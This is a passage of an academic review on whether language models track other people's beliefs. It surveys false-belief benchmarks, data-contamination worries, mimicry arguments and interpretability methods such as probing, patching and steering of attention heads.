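De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new way of thinking about minds. Their comparison of Claude with and without reasoning fits this view, but it uses only a few stories.

Results on more recent models are mixed. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote StorySim, a program that generates stories of a hundred events in which characters wander between rooms and sometimes meet. In 2026 they used it to test GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models. For one question, the models had to say where one character thinks a second character thinks a third is. A control question had the same answer but did not mention beliefs: when the first two were in a room with the third, where did the third go? Every model did worse on the belief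 question, and GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher on it than GPT-4. Twelve students averaged 96 per cent on stories from the same program.

The control question is a good idea, but it specifies which event to look for. For the question about beliefs, the model first has to work out which meeting matters, and this extra step may explain some of the difference. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

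### What word patterns alone can do

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, wanted to know how much of people's success could come from patterns in language. They tested 41 open-weight models, which wrote no reasoning. The models read stories that stopped just before the last word, for example "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations. John had been present when someone moved the book in half of the 192 versions and away in the other half.

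John's presence reliably affected the answers of 14 models, always in the right direction. The best models were correct 74.5 per cent of the time, the average model 56.4 per cent, and people 82.7 per cent. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about eight percentage points. Trott and colleagues conclude that a system can learn some sensitivity to what people know from patterns in text, but not as much as humans have. Their conclusion holds only for the models they tested, which did not include the strongest commercial ones.

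Both the models and the people were also more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". English speakers often say that someone "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, so a system could take the word alone as a cue that John is mistaken, without keeping track of where he was. The effect in people was about the same size as the average effect in the models, so exposure to language could fully account for it.

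### Games against a simulated opponent

The answer to a question about a story may be predictable from how such stories usually go, a weakness that games avoid. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 251 people and over 2,000 runs of several language models play two repeated games. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The other was rock-paper-scissors with the options renamed J, Q and Z, because models favour some of the usual words over others. The opponents in this game were programs at three levels of sophistication, and the most advanced took account of how the player was predicting its moves.

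GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first game and clearly better in the second. As opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. The researchers also fitted mathematical models of strategy to the players' choices. In the model that best described GPT-5's choices in the first game, a player considers how its own moves will change what the opponent expects.

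This is the strongest performance by a language model in any of these studies, but the comparison favoured GPT-5. Each prompt included a record of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and had only a few seconds per move. A more basic problem is that the opponent was a program without beliefs. To beat it, a player needs to work out how its next move depends on earlier moves. One can describe that dependence in terms of the opponent's expectations, but a behaviour-reader could learn it without the idea of an expectation. Sohail and colleagues accept that similar choices need not come from similar processes.

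### Why a new model is not a naive subject

A laboratory can obtain an untested language model much more easily than an untested chimpanzee, but the text used for the model's initial training, or pretraining, is likely to include the Sally and Anne story, many variants of it, Ullman's alterations, and arguments about what the tests show. In de Haan's study, the models' answers sometimes identified the task as a false-belief test.

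Writing new stories removes only the simplest problem, that a model may have memorised a particular answer. In a new story, someone still puts an object somewhere, leaves, and comes back after another person has moved it. A model that has learned hundreds of such plots can apply the usual ending even when the objects are new, such as a flower and a suitcase. A test also doesn't stay new for long. Trott and colleagues used passages that were original when they first appeared in a 2023 study, but several of the 41 models tested came out later.

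Testing many models is also less informative than testing many animals, because different developers collect much of the same text from the web. If 41 models make the same choice, they may all have learned the same pattern from the same text. The training studies are even less independent, because all four used versions of Qwen2.5.

Researchers can partly control for a model's familiarity with the test stories. Getachew and Saparov gave GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 the Sally and Anne story and then random stories of the same length. GPT-4's score fell from 100 to 75 per cent and R1's from 100 to 87, which showed that a familiar plot helps. They also searched C4, a large collection of web pages often used in pretraining, for any five-word sequence from their stories and found none. This makes it unlikely that a model had memorised the stories, but the training data could still have included them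 on pages outside C4, or included pages that describe the same situation in other words.

Open models allow a more thorough check if their developers also publish the training text, as some of those in Trott's sample did. A researcher could then search the text for the test and anything resembling it. She could also train two models on the same text, but remove all material about false-belief tests for one of them. If that model passed too, it could not have learned the answer from the tests. But novels, news reports and web posts are full of people who are mistaken about something, and removing them all would hardly leave enough text to teach a model English. The experiment would therefore control for exposure to the test, but it would leave open whether the remaining text had taught the model a rule or an idea of belief.

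### The gaming problem and mimicry

Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch argue that human-like behaviour is weaker evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel, in a language model than in an animal, because the model was trained on human text. They call this the gaming problem, though the model need not intend to deceive. If a crab tends its wound, that is some evidence that it feels pain. A language model has learned from many descriptions of how people in pain act and talk, so it can reproduce the signs of pain whether or not it feels anything.

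The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a related argument about consciousness, based on biological mimicry. A wasp's stripes are a good sign that it can sting, so birds avoid wasps. A harmless hoverfly has similar stripes because the resemblance keeps birds away, and a bird that knew this would have no reason to expect a sting from it. Schwitzgebel and Pober think a machine designed to talk like a person is in a similar position. They argue that its human-like talk is not a good reason to believe it is conscious, but they do not conclude that it isn't.

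Both arguments also apply to theory of mind. An ape that correctly predicts where Sally will look for her ball is unlikely to be repeating what others say about such cases, but a language model might be, so its success is weaker evidence of understanding. Its explanations are weaker evidence for the same reason, since people have often written sentences like "Sally did not see Anne move the ball."

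One reply is that an ability is harder to fake than a feeling. A program that correctly answers any sum can do arithmetic, even if it learned by copying accountants. People's writing depends on what they and their characters believe, so a system that predicts it well enough may have to keep track of beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann similarly argue that a simple training objective does not show that a model merely memorises. The objective determines which predictions count as good, but not how the model makes them.

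This reply is convincing only if the model succeeds across a very wide range of cases. Hi-ToM showed that a crude shortcut can do nearly as well as understanding on a narrow range, and a subtler rule might work on a wider range.

Another reply is that a model that only imitates people should not outperform them, as GPT-5 did at rock-paper-scissors. But developers also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, so imitation is no longer the only explanation of their abilities. This raises the same worry about theory-of-mind tests as it did with the chimpanzees, that rewards may have taught them to pass without understanding mental states.

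De Haan and colleagues avoid the problem by holding that a system has a skill if it acts as if it did. On their view, which is close to Dennett's, Ullman was still right to look for failures, because a gap in the skill has to appear somewhere in the behaviour. The mimicry argument does not undermine this view, but it is relevant to anyone who agrees with Block that the inner process matters to understanding.

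Baum pointed out that children also learn to talk about minds by copying adults, but few people doubt that a five-year-old who explains Sally's mistake has some idea of belief. One reason is that the child has a human brain, and adults with human brains think about beliefs. Even before the child speaks, then, it is likely that the child's explanation will have the same cause as an adult's. A language model has a very different structure and history, so the argument that its explanations share that cause must rely much more heavily on its behaviour.

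## What the inside of a model can add to its behaviour

Researchers can study an openly released language model in ways they can't study a chimpanzee. They can record every number the model calculates on the way to an answer, change some of them, and run it again on the same story.

Looking inside a model can help because systems that give the same answers may work them out differently. Keller and Eisenmann describe the three levels at which the vision researcher David Marr proposed to explain any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Behaviour shows most directly how well a system solves the problem, but the dispute about mental models concerns the procedure.

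Two simple programs could predict where Sally will look for her ball. One records where each person last saw the ball, and updates Sally's entry only while she is in the room. The other logs the ball's real movements and looks up where the ball was when Sally left. As long as Sally leaves only once, the programs always make the same prediction. But changing Sally's entry in the first program from "box" to "basket" changes only the prediction about her. The second program has no entry for Sally, so a programmer who altered its log to get the same prediction would also change what it reports about the ball.

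### Reading activity and changing it

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of unlabelled numbers, called the model's activity, and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. The last word's list after the final layer determines the next word.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 200 stories. In half of them Sally misses the ball being moved, and in the rest she watches it. The researcher records two numbers from a middle layer at the last word of each story. If the first number is usually larger when Sally missed the move, and the second is usually larger when she watched, the probe can learn to subtract the second from the first and output "missed" if the result is positive. If it then classifies 95 per cent of new stories correctly, the activity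 contains information about whether Sally missed the move. Real probes combine many more numbers, often in a similar way.

*CoSToM* (2026) states the hope behind much of this work, that a model which genuinely understands a social situation must encode people's beliefs, desires and intentions in its activity. That is plausible, but a model doesn't necessarily understand everything a probe can read from its activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activity can hold "leftover" information that later steps never use.

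Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could never help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of other sentences from the models' activity 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was about as accurate as when the training included both tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with.

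Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself, which can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers sometimes train it on random labels to see how much it can memorise, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. In the invented example, the researcher runs the model on a story in which Sally missed the move, gets the answer "box", and saves the two numbers. The researcher then runs the model on a matched story in which Sally watched the move, and replaces the same two numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "basket" to "box", the numbers help to determine it. If it stays the same, either the model doesn't rely on them in this story or another part of the model makes up for the change. Researchers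 call this patching. In a related method, steering, they push the activity in a chosen direction instead of copying it from another story.

Probing and steering can disagree for most of a model's training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied Pythia, a family of open models saved at different stages of training. After only 1,000 training steps, probes could read the target information almost perfectly in models of every size. But steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. The steering method was deliberately simple, so a more elaborate one might have worked. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch with a probe for truthfulness. The features that best matched the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used.

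An intervention that changes the answer can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set twelve of a model's neurons to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. This reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model apparently needed the same signal from these neurons for every question, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

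### Beer, coffee and tea

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used probing and steering on two seven-billion-parameter models given stories about belief. The researchers could use probes to decode separately what a character believed and what was actually true, and steering along the probes' directions changed the models' scores.

It is hard to tell from a changed score what caused the change. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. They concluded that emotional understanding was responsible, because probes detected more emotion-related activity after the steering. But that activity may have been a side effect of the steering rather than the cause of the improvement, which is the usual problem with evidence from probes.

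It is more convincing to predict a specific and unlikely answer, as Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model first labels people, objects and drinks by order of appearance, works out that the answer is the second drink, and only then looks back to retrieve the word.

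They tested this with another story in which Carla comes first and the drink is tea. When they copied activity from a late layer of that run into the original run, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by that layer the activity contained the word itself. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the answer changed to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, as expected if the copied activity represented "the first drink".

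The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a procedure to answer such questions and has not simply memorised the answers. Prakash and colleagues found the same procedure in three models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. It is less clear that the procedure has much to do with belief, since the same labels would help a model remember which drink belongs to whom.

Other stories included a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model seemed to store a separate label for who could observe whom. In one story a character could see the other's actions, and in a second story the character could not. Copying the activity for this sentence from the first story into the second changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. This comes closest to a representation of seeing, but the stories state who can observe whom, so the model doesn't have to work it out from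 eyes, doors or screens. When the stories had three characters, none of the models could reliably answer questions that depended on who could see whom.

### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated whether a model's procedure is specific to belief. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some tests on Gemma-2-27B-it.

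They examined the models' attention heads. An attention head is a component that calculates a weight for each earlier word and gathers information from those words in proportion to the weights. Engineers call these weights attention, but the term does not imply that the model attends to anything as a person does. The Qwen model has 1,920 heads in 48 layers.

Sahin and colleagues wrote matched prompts in which something either went out of date or kept up with a change.

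| Kind of prompt | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards | Where does the photograph show it? |
| Python code | The program copies a list, then changes an item in the original | The program gives the list a second name, an alias, then changes an item | What is that item in the copy, or under the second name? |

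Other prompts were about dyed hair and a library book. The researchers paired prompts that differed in the correct answer, in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, or in both. They then copied one head's output at the last word from one prompt to the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards the answer they had predicted.

Suppose Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first prompt, and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. Both prompts ask where Alice thinks the truck is, and the correct answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both.

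Two largely separate groups of heads had such effects. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to divergence, meaning a mismatch between the current state of the world and a belief, photograph or list. The other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When a pair differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler tests (r = 0.98). The divergence effects alone predicted the combined effect less well (r = 0.81). Gemma showed the same pattern.

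Mostly the same heads tracked divergence in all three kinds of prompt. Their effects on beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photographs and at 0.87 with their effects on code. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads with the average divergence signal from each kind of prompt. The table shows each signal's effect on each kind of prompt, as a percentage of the effect of the signal taken from that same kind.

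| Prompts steered | Belief signal | Photograph signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A signal taken from photographs changed answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one taken from beliefs. Shuffling the signals among the heads removed nearly all the effect. But the transfer was uneven, and the link with code was clearly weaker than the link between beliefs and photographs.

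In a further test, the researchers changed the model's activity just before the last retrieval heads. Adding the false-belief signal to true-belief stories made these heads give more weight to the old location, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent. A random change of the same size reduced it only to 85.8 per cent. Subtracting the signal from false-belief stories shifted the heads' weight to the current location, yet accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent. The words these heads draw information from therefore affect the answer but don't determine it alone.

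In all the stories, the outdated answer was the location mentioned first, so the signal might have meant "choose the first location". The researchers tested this using programs in which they matched the position of the correct answer. Copying the outputs of the same heads still changed the model's preference, which makes the simpler explanation unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out for the stories.

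Sahin and colleagues do not claim that the models lack any mechanism specific to belief. They tested only simple stories with one change, two possible answers and no beliefs about beliefs, and they leave open whether the models think about minds at all. They also copied the heads' outputs only at the last word, which does not show how the model works out earlier in the story, from a phrase such as "unable to see the truck", that Alice missed the move. It may use an idea of seeing or a cue rule.

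### What a model learns first

A model that tracks belief properly should also keep track of who did what. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, examined whether models learn to track who did what before tracking belief. They tested versions of Pythia and of another open family, Olmo2, saved at many stages of training. This let them follow how the abilities developed, although they measured only the models' answers.

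Pythia models stayed at chance on belief questions at every size, and so did the smallest Olmo2 model. The Olmo2 models with seven and thirteen billion parameters rose above chance late in training. They had been trained on about four to five trillion words or pieces of words, compared with 0.3 trillion for Pythia, so both model size and the amount of training text seem to matter.

The largest Olmo2 model generally learned to report the facts of a story before it learned to answer questions about false beliefs. One would expect this order if belief tracking builds on a model of the situation, but also if questions about facts are just easier.

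The model's mistakes are more informative. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model could usually report where an object was at the start and end of a story, and who had moved it. But when completing a sentence like "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it tended to favour the garage, although Marta had put the wine in the fridge herself. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had a false belief, as if his belief had interfered with hers. It also tended to name Marta as the person who put the wine in the garage. Rewording the questions about who did what made little difference.

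Late in the main stage of training, the model suddenly improved at some false-belief questions and got worse at true-belief questions containing "thinks". A growing preference for answering with the old location would produce both changes. Part of the model's apparent learning about false beliefs may therefore be this preference. However, its later training did improve its answers to false-belief questions without "thinks".

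### Is a mismatch detector enough?

In people, reasoning about false beliefs and reasoning about outdated photographs seem to involve partly different abilities, as the results from autistic children suggested. Sahin and colleagues also cite brain scans in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the right side of the brain, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although some researchers question what this means. The Qwen model, by contrast, appears to handle both with much of the same machinery.

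This counts against a model of belief with its own machinery, at least for the step that Sahin and colleagues measured. It is much weaker evidence against understanding. People also use memory and language to reason about belief, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand it. Anyone who understands belief has to notice when someone's belief no longer fits the facts, and they could sensibly use a general mismatch detector to do so.

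A mismatch detector isn't enough, though. An old photograph or a copied list can also be out of date, but neither holds a mistaken belief or makes plans. Because of her belief, Alice will go to Elm Avenue and be surprised to find the street empty, unless Bob phones her first and she changes her mind. A system that treated her belief only as a stored value could predict where she will go but would have no basis for predicting her surprise.

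Researchers could test for this by altering the divergence signal once and asking several questions, such as whether Alice would be surprised to see the truck on Juniper Lane, whether Bob could play a trick on her, and whether she would need directions. If that single change shifted all the answers in the right direction, the signal would be acting as an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. The signal would also have to be specific to Alice, so that altering it didn't change the model's answers about Bob's beliefs. Olmo2 confused Marta with David, so researchers can't assume that the signal is specific to one person.

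### From one model to another

A result from one model may not hold for another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several ways in which two models might share a mechanism. For example, they might have parts that do the same job, or those parts might be in the same place or appear at the same point in training. Trott tested for these similarities in attention heads that attend to the previous word, using four small Pythia models and comparing nine copies of each that differed only in their random starting values. The heads developed at very similar times, after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more.

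It is therefore safer to expect divergence heads somewhere in another model than in layers 29 to 35 specifically. The results from Gemma and Prakash's three models fit this expectation, but models with similar designs and training text provide only partly independent evidence.

A mechanism may vary even within one model. When Prakash and colleagues tried a different set of belief stories, they found signs of the same procedure, but it used different parts of the model's activity. Yavuz found that altering a group of neurons had similar effects on rewordings of a question but much weaker effects on other questions. In many cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. So even when one group affects an answer, the model may have another way of producing it.

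The leading commercial models are the hardest to assess because outsiders can't inspect their internal activity. Many of them also write out long reasoning before they answer, while these experiments mostly measured the prediction of a single next word. A model that writes "Alice did not see the truck move" can use that sentence later, so it may rely less on its internal activity to keep track of what Alice saw.

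### What the activity stands for

Evidence from inside a model can also fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of over 500 consistent interpretations each. They also matched two different procedures to the network in a total of 159 ways, all of which passed the standard intervention test. Larger networks trained on harder tasks may allow fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that they do.

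Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any procedure if they may translate the network's activity into the procedure's steps in any way, however complicated. They also got perfect scores on an intervention test with untrained language models, whose settings were random. Behavioural tests have a similar problem, because a sceptic with enough freedom can write a behaviour rule that fits any result.

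Most researchers limit this freedom by allowing only simple, linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this practice some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it stores non-linearly. The objection is also weaker against the main results on belief, because Prakash's and Sahin's groups copied whole stretches of activity from one run to another, without a complicated translation, and the answers changed as they had predicted.

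Even if researchers knew exactly how a model computed its answer, they would still need to decide what its states represent. Buckner thinks neither side has explained this for apes. The divergence signal might stand for "Alice's belief is out of date", "use the stored value" or "Alice had no clear line of gaze when the truck moved". Interventions show what the signal does in the model, but researchers also need a theory of representation to determine which of these descriptions is true, given what the signal does.

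New stories could at least rule out some of the descriptions. None of these experiments tested for an idea of attention as an inner state, because their stories made it clear who had seen or heard about the change. A researcher could write a story in which Alice faces the truck with her eyes open but is too deep in thought to notice it leave. If copying the model's activity from this story into one in which she watches the truck closely made the model predict that she would go back to Elm Avenue, the model would be tracking something other than her line of gaze. A sceptic could answer that the model had only learned to treat "deep in thought" as another cue.
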